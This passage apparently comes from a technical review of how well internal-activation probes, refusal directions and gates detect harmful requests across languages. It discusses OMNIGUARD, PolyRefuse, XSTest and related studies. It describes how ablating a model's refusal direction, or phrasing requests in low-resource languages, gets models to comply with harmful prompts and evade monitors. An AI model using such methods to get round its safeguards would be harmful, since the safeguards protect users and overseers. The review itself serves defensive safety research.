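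A shift is also easier to correct than a weakened score. A developer needs a way to identify each message's language and enough harmless text in that language to set a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate. However, harmless text alone isn't enough to measure how many attacks the new threshold catches. Correcting a weakened score usually requires harmful examples as well, to train new weights.

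New probe weights will help only if the activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *a* can fall because that difference has disappeared or because it now points in another direction. In the example, rotating *d* by about 76 degrees without changing its length would reduce *a* from 4 to 1. A probe retrained in that language could recover the full gap if the noise was the same in every direction. Studies of refusal have measured whether such directions remain parallel across languages.

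Evidence of shared meaning gives some reason to expect *a* to hold up in the middle layers, at least in languages the model knows well, but we can infer much less about *m* from it. If a model represented an English request as (10, 10, 2) and its translation as (10, 10, −2), the cosine similarity of the two vectors would be 0.96, but a probe that used only the third number would score them 2 and −2. Real vectors have thousands of entries, so they can be even more similar overall and still differ in the direction a probe uses.

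These findings suggest that English-trained probes should transfer best from middle layers, in larger models, and to languages and scripts that are common in the training data. Researchers still have to test real probes on harmful and harmless requests in each language to learn how much performance they lose and whether a new threshold would restore it.

### A detector built on shared layers

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, used shared representations to choose where to place a detector. Their measure, the U-Score, compares the vectors of English sentences with those of their translations. Write *eᵢ* for the vector of the *i*-th English sentence and *lᵢ* for the vector of its translation:

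U = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j

The first average covers sentences paired with their own translations, and the second covers sentences paired with translations of other sentences. If the averages were 0.8 and 0.5, the U-Score would be 0.3. A high score means that the vectors depend more on a sentence's meaning than on its language.

Verma and colleagues calculated the score at each layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, such as English with every letter moved along the alphabet. The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 for natural languages and was much lower for ciphers.

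The U-Score measures something close to what keeps *a* large, but a shift in *m* hardly affects it. If the model added the same vector to every Swahili sentence, both averages would change by about the same amount, so their difference would stay nearly the same. With dot products instead of cosines, the changes would cancel exactly. The comparison by Wu and colleagues has the same limitation, because it also subtracts the similarity of unrelated sentences.

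The detector averages the layer-57 vectors over all the tokens in a prompt and passes the result to a small neural network with two hidden layers. Verma and colleagues trained it on 2,800 prompts, half of them harmful, in 37 of the 73 languages and ciphers. The 37 included Swahili, Tamil and Maori. OMNIGUARD's results therefore don't show that a detector trained only on English works in other languages. Training on many languages can teach a classifier to ignore directions that only reflect differences between languages, which training on English alone can't do.

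The detector averaged 86.22% accuracy in natural languages and 73.06% on ciphers. The table compares it with two guards that read text: PolyGuard, trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and the stricter version of Nvidia's AegisGuard.

| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
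| AegisGuard, strict | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

OMNIGUARD's accuracy was less than three percentage points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while PolyGuard's was about 15 points lower, although PolyGuard was more accurate than OMNIGUARD in high-resource languages. OMNIGUARD was trained on 37 of 73 languages and ciphers. On seven translated test sets, its accuracy averaged 84.9% across all 73 and 81.9% on those left out of its training. A version of PolyGuard trained further on the same 37 reached 75.1% on those left out.

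These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work in use. Several of the test sets, such as MultiJail and AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. This may be why AegisGuard did so well on ciphers, which it probably couldn't read. On four sets that also contain harmless text, OMNIGUARD's accuracy was between about 69% and 77%. Verma and colleagues also found that the detector could be fairly accurate in languages where the underlying model was near chance at telling positive from negative reviews. It may detect harm from a few recognizable words or simply flag unfamiliar text.

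The choice of layer did matter. On the same four sets, classifiers trained on layer 57 averaged 73.4%, against 64.4% for layer 10, 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer. This supports the idea that the middle layers are the most useful, but the comparison included no other layers near 57, so it doesn't show that the U-Score identifies the best layer.

In a separate experiment, Verma and colleagues trained the detector only on English and tested it on requests disguised as computer code. Its accuracy began near 50%, or chance, but approached 100% after it learned from fewer than five examples. A shift in the scores could produce this pattern by moving nearly all of them to one side of the threshold while keeping harmful and harmless requests separate. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the detector may have learned to tell the collections apart.

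### English-trained toxicity detectors

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from English more directly in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They trained linear classifiers to detect toxic text from the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B, an earlier open Google model. On Spanish, Russian and German text, classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15–20% lower than those trained on the test language. These languages have plenty of text online, so the loss could well be larger in Yoruba or Amharic.

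Part of the loss may come from differences between the datasets rather than from how the model represents languages. Toxic posts in Russian and English probably differ in their targets and insults, and annotators may have different standards. A classifier trained on Russian posts can learn patterns specific to them that an English-trained one can't, even if the model represents translations identically. Comparing classifiers on translations of the same posts would separate the two effects.

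In related languages, the English-trained classifier did worse on posts translated into English than on the originals, perhaps because translation softens or garbles insults. The gap between English-trained and native classifiers stayed about the same whether Gallifant and colleagues used a tenth of the training data or all of it. More English examples can make the classifier's weights more precise, but they don't change where another language's vectors lie.

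It is unclear whether sparse-autoencoder features transfer better than the activations themselves. The features produced the highest F1 scores, but their results varied more between languages and layers, and a simpler method that used only a few features did better on average. F1 also depends on the threshold, so the 15–20% loss could come from shifted scores, weakened scores or both. An AUROC for each language would show how much of the loss a new threshold could recover.

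## The refusal direction across languages

A model that refuses harmful requests in both English and Thai may or may not use the same internal mechanism for both. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations and checking whether it still refuses. The results show that languages share much of the mechanism, but this is weaker evidence about probes than it might seem.

### Computing and testing the direction

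Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through a model, average the activations of each group at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

This direction is the *d* from the earlier scoring example, measured at a particular layer and token position. Each layer gives several candidates, one for each of the last few tokens before the reply. The researchers keep the candidate whose removal reduces refusals the most.

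To remove a direction, they first scale *r* to length 1, written *r̂*, and then subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

For example, if *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 5), then *r̂·h* is 7 and the new vector is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6), or (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with *r̂* is zero. Researchers remove the direction this way at every layer and token, and the model then answers most harmful requests. To add the direction, they replace *h* with *h* + *αr* at a single layer, where *α* sets the strength. This can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

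The calculation compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refused prompts with answered ones. Only the effects of removing or adding the resulting direction justify calling it a refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues calculate a direction in nearly the same way but call it a harmfulness direction. Later work treats recognizing harm and refusing as separate steps.

A single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals of tasks the model can't do. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions together did not fully capture refusal outside safety contexts. The multilingual studies cover only refusals of harmful requests, where one direction has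 a large effect.

### The English direction in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts per language. They calculated each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, after discarding harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. They report compliance rates, the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse. Like the attack success rates in *Minionese*, these rates include useless answers.

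With its activations unchanged, Gemma-2-9B complied with less than 8% of the harmful prompts in every language except Yoruba, where it complied with 56.6%. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance to 87% in Yoruba and increased it sharply in all the other languages. The results were similar for models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families.

Removing a refusal direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the model had normally refused. Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also transferred well. The Yoruba direction mostly did not transfer, although it worked better on Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other models do.

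Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that the directions are nearly parallel. The cosine similarity between one language's refusal direction and another's harmful–harmless difference was consistently high near the layer from which they took the refusal direction. But harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in other languages than in English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

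| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, compliance | Llama-3.1-8B, silhouette | Gemma-2-9B, compliance | Gemma-2-9B, silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues think this poorer separation is a key reason why models comply with harmful requests in other languages. The Gemma figures fit that explanation, but the Llama figures don't. Llama's harmful and harmless prompts were better separated in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful ones in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Yoruba prompts forming compact groups, but the silhouette score may be the wrong measure. It counts distance in every direction, so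 two groups can be well separated even if neither extends far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so its results may not hold for other low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a form of Persian written in Cyrillic). Belarusian is in class 3 of the scheme by Joshi and colleagues, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba.

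Ivanova tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova then calculated a direction from each language except Yoruba, removed it, and measured compliance again. Each row of the table shows the result of removing one direction.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
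|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Taken at face value, the last row suggests that the Tajik direction works better on Bashkir prompts (88.6%) than on Belarusian ones (71.9%). But the model was already complying with 87.9% of the Bashkir prompts, so there was little left to change. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the increase in compliance by the largest increase possible:

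corrected effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For the Tajik direction and Bashkir prompts, this is (0.886 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or 0.06, so removing the direction eliminated only about 6% of the remaining refusals. For Belarusian prompts, the corrected effect is 0.63, about ten times as large. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik by only seven percentage points, but after correction the effect is large, at 89% of the possible increase.

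Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any of the four languages. That is true for Bashkir and Tajik prompts, where the corrected effects were close to zero or negative, but too strong for the Tajik direction on Belarusian and English prompts, where the corrected effects were 0.63 and 0.30. After the Tajik direction was removed, the 95% confidence interval for English compliance was 29.6% to 37.2%, far above the original 4.9%. The Bashkir direction also had a corrected effect of about 0.25 on Belarusian, though almost none on English.

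However, the correction magnifies small changes when few refusals remain. The Belarusian direction's effect on Bashkir prompts, 0.13, amounts to about nine prompts out of 572 and could be due to chance. Removing the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts gives −1.30, although compliance falls by only about 16 points. That fall is still too large to be chance, and it is odd because removing a refusal direction should not make a model refuse more. The vector that Ivanova extracted from Bashkir prompts probably represents something other than refusal.

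There are a few possible reasons for this. The method relies on harmful prompts that the model tends to refuse, and in Bashkir and Tajik it refuses only about one in ten, which leaves few examples to average. Layer 30, which supplied the English direction, may also be the wrong layer for these two languages. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one (a cosine of about −0.01), but their similarity peaked around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the peak was around layers 20 to 25. Finally, the prompts may contain translation errors. They were machine translations that Ivanova checked using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native speakers of the three target languages. She is least confident in the Bashkir versions.

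Adding the English direction also had uneven effects. It cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern on Gemma, where adding it cut compliance to 0% in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

### Why a shared control is not a working detector

Removal and addition show that a direction can control refusal in a language. They don't show that harmful requests in that language activate it. An invented example makes the difference clear. Suppose a model refuses whenever *r̂·h* is above 4, and that typical requests have these values:

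| | English, harmful | English, harmless | Bashkir, harmful | Bashkir, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Direction removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 added | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Without intervention, the model refuses harmful requests in English and answers everything in Bashkir. Adding 4 along the English refusal direction makes it refuse harmful Bashkir requests, so that direction controls refusal in Bashkir even though no Bashkir request causes a refusal on its own. The addition also makes the model refuse harmless requests in both languages. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova report compliance rates after addition for harmful prompts, so their results can't show whether the model still answered harmless ones.

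A probe that read the same value with a threshold of 4 would miss every harmful request in Bashkir. A new threshold would not fully solve the problem, because the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks from 5 in English to 1 in Bashkir. A probe therefore depends on how far harmful requests in each language move along the direction without the researcher's intervention.

Ifebi and colleagues measured this gap in three small models. They adjusted the English refusal direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts in English and in the other languages of *Minionese*. The average gap outside English was 5.3 in Qwen (9.7 in English), 3.8 in Aya (6.1 in English) and 0.75 in Llama (2.8 in English). In all three models, it was close to zero for Swahili and for the lowest tier of languages, which includes Yoruba and Zulu. Ifebi and colleagues describe the refusal mechanism in these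 languages as "intact but untriggered". This fits the downward shift in scores that Aziz and colleagues observed in low-resource languages, where they had to add more of their direction to produce refusals.

Parallel directions don't rule out a narrow gap, because cosine similarity ignores length. If *r* is the harmful–harmless difference in English and *r*₂ the difference in another language, the gap along the English direction, as a share of the English gap, is:

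relative gap = cos(r, r₂) × (length of r₂ / length of r)

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, report both the direction and the length of the harmful–harmless difference for Sarvam-30B, an Indian model. In the middle of the network, the differences for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam were nearly parallel to the English one, with cosines of about 0.90. But their lengths were between 22 and 25, compared with 37.4 for English. Measured along the English direction, the gap between harmful and harmless requests was therefore only about 53% to 60% as large as in English. An English-trained probe might still rank requests well in these languages, but a threshold set on English scores would probably miss more harmful ones.

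In African languages, the directions may not even be parallel. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) calculated the relative gap for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with seven or eight billion parameters, using translated prompts that native speakers had corrected. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the relative gap was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Results were similar when native speakers rewrote the prompts to suit local culture, so literal translation doesn't seem to be the cause.

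These figures may be too pessimistic. In half of the combinations the gap was negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. If the model had merely failed to detect the harm, the gap should have been near zero. The negative gaps may have arisen because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in other ways, such as topic or length, or because layer 16 is a poor choice for some languages, as layer 30 seems to have been for Bashkir. The model also matters, since *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal is largely independent of language in some architectures but not in others.

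The refusal direction is also unlikely to detect harmless injected instructions like the bakery's, in Swahili or in English.

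## English-trained harmfulness probes in other languages

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same either way. If the harm registers in the model's activations, a probe can flag the request even when the model doesn't refuse it. Otherwise, the probe will miss the same requests that refusal training misses.

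### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat template adds after the instruction. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The activations mainly reflected harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second.

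Zhao and colleagues supported this with an intervention in which they asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. When they added a harmfulness direction, calculated from activations at the end of the instruction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", even though that direction makes a model refuse harmless requests.

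They also built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's refusals with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, which reads text. So a probe can add protection where refusal fails, but this result doesn't show that the model still represents a request as harmful when refusal fails because of the language.

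### Refusals and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

To test this directly, Aziz and colleagues extended the PolyRefuse prompts from 14 languages to 23. Ten of these are high-resource, seven are mid-resource and six are low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The translations came from Google Translate. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, mid-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
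|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Individual languages differ more than the tiers do. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts and Qwen refused 22.9%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals there were unrelated to harm. In Yoruba, Qwen refused more of the harmful prompts (43.5%), but it also refused 39.8% of the harmless ones.

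The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. On the same Yoruba prompts, Gemma failed to refuse 33.4% by Aziz and colleagues' count and 56.6% by Wang and colleagues' count. Aziz and colleagues used a language model that tends to label too many responses as refusals, which may explain part of the difference.

To measure harmfulness, Aziz and colleagues calculated one direction from the pooled prompts of all ten high-resource languages, rather than from English alone. A prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with this direction. Pooling may cancel out features peculiar to one language, so a probe trained only on English could well do worse.

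They used the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals the most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Removing the direction at that layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. The activations in those languages contain something that distinguishes the two groups, so a complete lack of information about harm can't explain the low refusal rates.

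An AUROC of 0.85 is still far too low for a usable monitor. In the simple scoring model used earlier, with normally distributed noise, it corresponds to a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between the mean harmful and harmless scores. At a false-positive rate of 1%, such a probe would catch about 19% of attacks. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 50%, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch 83%.

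Aziz and colleagues also found that harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages. They treat this mainly as a shift in scores that a new threshold can correct, but the lower AUROCs suggest that the gap between harmful and harmless scores also narrowed.

Oppong and colleagues had much less success with directions and probes trained only on English. Their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts well in English but often gave harmful Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe, though Swahili prompts in Llama got higher probabilities. A shift alone could produce the low probabilities, but not the near-zero and negative gaps they measured along the English direction.

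The disagreement in Qwen more likely comes from the pooled direction and the different prompts than from the choice of layer, since one study used layer 15 and the other layer 16. Oppong and colleagues used a different set of harmful questions, corrected by native speakers.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

If the main problem is a shift, a few labelled prompts in the new language should correct it. Aziz and colleagues chose a threshold for each low-resource language by maximizing F1 on a few harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. Thresholds from the high-resource languages were often poor, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two examples of each kind often gave a clear improvement.

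With so few examples, keeping the pooled direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than calculating a new direction. This makes sense, because a few examples can set one number more reliably than the thousands that make up a direction. A random direction with a threshold chosen the same way did worse, so the improvement didn't come from the threshold alone.

They then replaced the single direction with ten, each combining the harmfulness directions of the individual high-resource languages, and trained a logistic regression on prompts' scores for these ten directions. This classifier matched or beat a version of OMNIGUARD trained on the same data, with the clearest improvement on Qwen.

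Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. When the examples came from a different language instead of the one being tested, the average F1 fell from 0.912 to 0.908 on Gemma, from 0.843 to 0.792 on Qwen, and from 0.804 to 0.628 on Llama. A developer might therefore manage without examples in every language on Gemma, but probably not on Llama.

Aziz and colleagues also tested the classifiers on MultiJail and on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts that raise no alarm. The best Gemma classifier scored 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety, while Llama's best scores were 0.765 and 0.713.

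Machine translation of the harmful prompts therefore can't explain all of the transfer. But neither collection includes matching harmless prompts, so the harmless examples again came from PolyRefuse or translations of it. The classifiers did worst on requests about private information, misleading claims and excessive reliance on chatbots. Aziz and colleagues point out that such requests are worded less directly than many about weapons or crime, and a classifier that depends on telltale words would struggle with the same requests.

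### Turning the score into a refusal

Aziz and colleagues used the classifier to control a gate inside the model. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the gate adds the pooled direction to the activations at one layer, which pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise, it removes the part of the activations along that direction. The amount added is the distance from the lower quartile of harmless scores to the upper quartile of harmful scores in the high-resource languages.

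The table gives selectivity averaged over the six low-resource languages. Selectivity is the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the refusal rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

| Model | No gate | Gate, high-resource data only | Gate, with 64 examples in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
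| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Half of the 64 examples were harmful. In Burmese, the fully calibrated gate raised Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts from 54.9% to 85.1%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 3.8% to 5.8%. Without calibration, the gate made Llama less selective than it was with no gate.

With the same data, two earlier methods of changing activations, CAST and AdaSteer, had average selectivities of 33.6 and 6.8. Neither improved on the unmodified models' 34.0, and AdaSteer scored so low because it made the models refuse 52.8% of harmless prompts. The gate's gain of about 20 points over no gate is therefore a more useful measure of what it achieves than its large margin over these two methods.

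In Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 67.8% of such prompts, but the model answered them even after the gate added the direction. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts correctly but the model still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful prompts after the intervention. A probe that only flagged harmful prompts would have been more useful there than the gate.

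On the harmful IndoSafety prompts, the gate raised refusals from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Adding the direction to every prompt raised them slightly further, to 71.5%, 92.7% and 62.4%. The classifier missed only about 5% of the harmful prompts, but the test included no harmless ones, so it doesn't measure how many of those the gate would wrongly refuse.

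Aziz and colleagues argue that the gate leaves the models' usefulness intact, because their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed. But in the four low-resource languages tested, the models had little ability to lose, since the unmodified models scored only 23.0% to 34.5% and guessing among four answers gives 25%.

Those scores also raise a doubt about the harmfulness results. A model that does little better than guessing in Amharic may not identify the purpose of an Amharic request, but it could still recognize a few words such as "bomb" or "steal". Recognizing them would be enough to distinguish PolyRefuse's harmful prompts from its harmless ones, which come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions on unrelated subjects.

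### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda make this objection in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, a direct reply to Aziz and colleagues. They trained probes on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, using two sets of prompts. The easy set pairs harmful requests from AdvBench with Alpaca instructions. A classifier that used only prompt length would already reach an AUROC of 0.688 on this set.

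The hard set is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which was written to find models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, such as replacing the process with a person. Length barely separates the safe questions from the unsafe ones, with an AUROC of 0.534. The table gives the results for both sets on Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

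| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
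| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy set, the probes work nearly as well in Swahili as in English. On the hard set, they perform only slightly worse in the high- and mid-resource languages but much worse in the other three. Qwen's 95% confidence interval for Amharic runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may be no better than chance there. By the same calculation as before, a probe with an AUROC of 0.79, as in Swahili and Telugu, would catch about 12% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

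Balani and Panda wrongly describe XSTest's contrast set as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". In XSTest, those 200 prompts are unsafe. Taken literally, their description means the experiment compared safe prompts with other safe prompts. This is almost certainly a writing error, because the group sizes match XSTest's and the probe could hardly have reached 0.997 in English if both groups had been safe.

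More importantly, the two conditions differ in more than their harmless prompts. The harmful prompts also change, from AdvBench's instructions to XSTest's short questions. Each condition also has its own probe, and the one for the hard set was trained on XSTest's English prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a monitor trained on ordinary harmful and harmless data would classify a harmless Swahili prompt that resembles a harmful one.

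Such a monitor can make errors even in the language it was trained on. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes trained on broad data on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. (Balani and Panda quote lower figures, 0.590 to 0.690, for this work.) At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones. They raised few false alarms on XSTest, so harmless requests that share a topic with harmful ones seem to be a harder test than those that share only words with them. XSTest results may therefore understate the problem in every language.

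The test prompts in other languages were also translations of the prompts the probe was trained on. With 450 prompts and 3,584 numbers per activation vector, a probe can partly memorize its training examples, and a French translation may be close enough to the original for this to improve the probe's accuracy. Transfer would then look better than it is, especially in languages the model represents much like English. This could exaggerate the difference between French and Swahili, but it is no reason to think the Swahili result is too low.

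### Translation, tokens and layers

Bad translation could also explain the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small open model and checked its work by translating them back into English. They compared the result with the original using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap in short sequences of characters.

Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have almost the same chrF, at about 68, but the drop in AUROC between the easy and hard sets on Qwen was 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Swahili and Mandarin also have similar chrF scores (61.9 and 62.4), but their drops were 0.204 and 0.035. General translation quality therefore can't be the main cause of the drops, except perhaps in Amharic, which has by far the lowest chrF (55.5).

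However, chrF could miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. Fifty of XSTest's safe prompts depend on English words with two meanings or on figures of speech, such as "killing time". French and Spanish have the same idiom, but in a language without it, a word-for-word translation could turn a harmless question into a strange or violent one. Translating that back would restore the original English and get a high chrF score. Some prompts labelled harmless might therefore no longer be clearly harmless in Telugu or Swahili. Checking this would require native speakers, which the study did not have.

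Tokenization is another possible explanation for the drops. Qwen uses 8.19 tokens in Telugu and 5.16 in Amharic for each word of the English original. Languages that needed more tokens per English word tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya. But Hindi needs 5.34 tokens on Qwen, more than Amharic, and its drop was only 0.069.

After controlling for chrF, the correlation between resource tier and the drop was about 0.70 on both models and statistically significant (p = 0.038 on Qwen and 0.032 on Aya). After controlling for fertility as well, it fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither is significant. Nine languages, only three of them low-resource, are too few to separate the effects of resource tier and fertility.

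The controls don't account for layer depth. For each condition, Balani and Panda chose the layer with the highest English AUROC. This was layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 of 28 for the hard set on Qwen, and layer 3 and layer 20 of 32 on Aya. The easy and hard results behind the low-resource drop therefore come from different layers as well as different prompts. Some of the drop could come from using a late layer that works for English but not for Swahili, as Karne's results for Serbian suggest. Balani and Panda collected activations at every layer, so reporting the hard-set results at layer 13 would largely settle this.

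Token position further complicates the result. Balani and Panda say their probe targets harmfulness, not refusal, but they read the last token of the full chat prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect the coming reply. If the model is about to answer both harmful and harmless Swahili questions, their activations might look similar at that position even if they differed at the end of the instruction. Token position can't be the whole explanation, because the probe still worked in Swahili on the easy set, which used the same position.

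Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself gets worse in low-resource languages, but their results don't show that the information is missing. An English probe would also fail if the difference between harmful and harmless questions lay in another direction in Swahili. Training a probe on Swahili activations would test this. Their results do show that a high AUROC on easy examples is poor evidence of a working detector, which weakens Aziz and colleagues' case for an intact signal.

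### Probes trained in each language

Ifebi and colleagues trained probes of this kind on the same two models and on Llama-3.1-8B, using the pairs of harmful and harmless requests in *Minionese*. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence is paired with one for a letter encouraging peace. For each of the 18 languages, they trained a probe on some of the translated prompts and tested it on the rest.

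AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in the top three tiers, which include Swahili. It was lower in the lowest tier and approached chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers of all three models. So in Swahili, where translated requests nearly always got past Qwen and Aya, the activations still contained information that a Swahili-trained probe could use.

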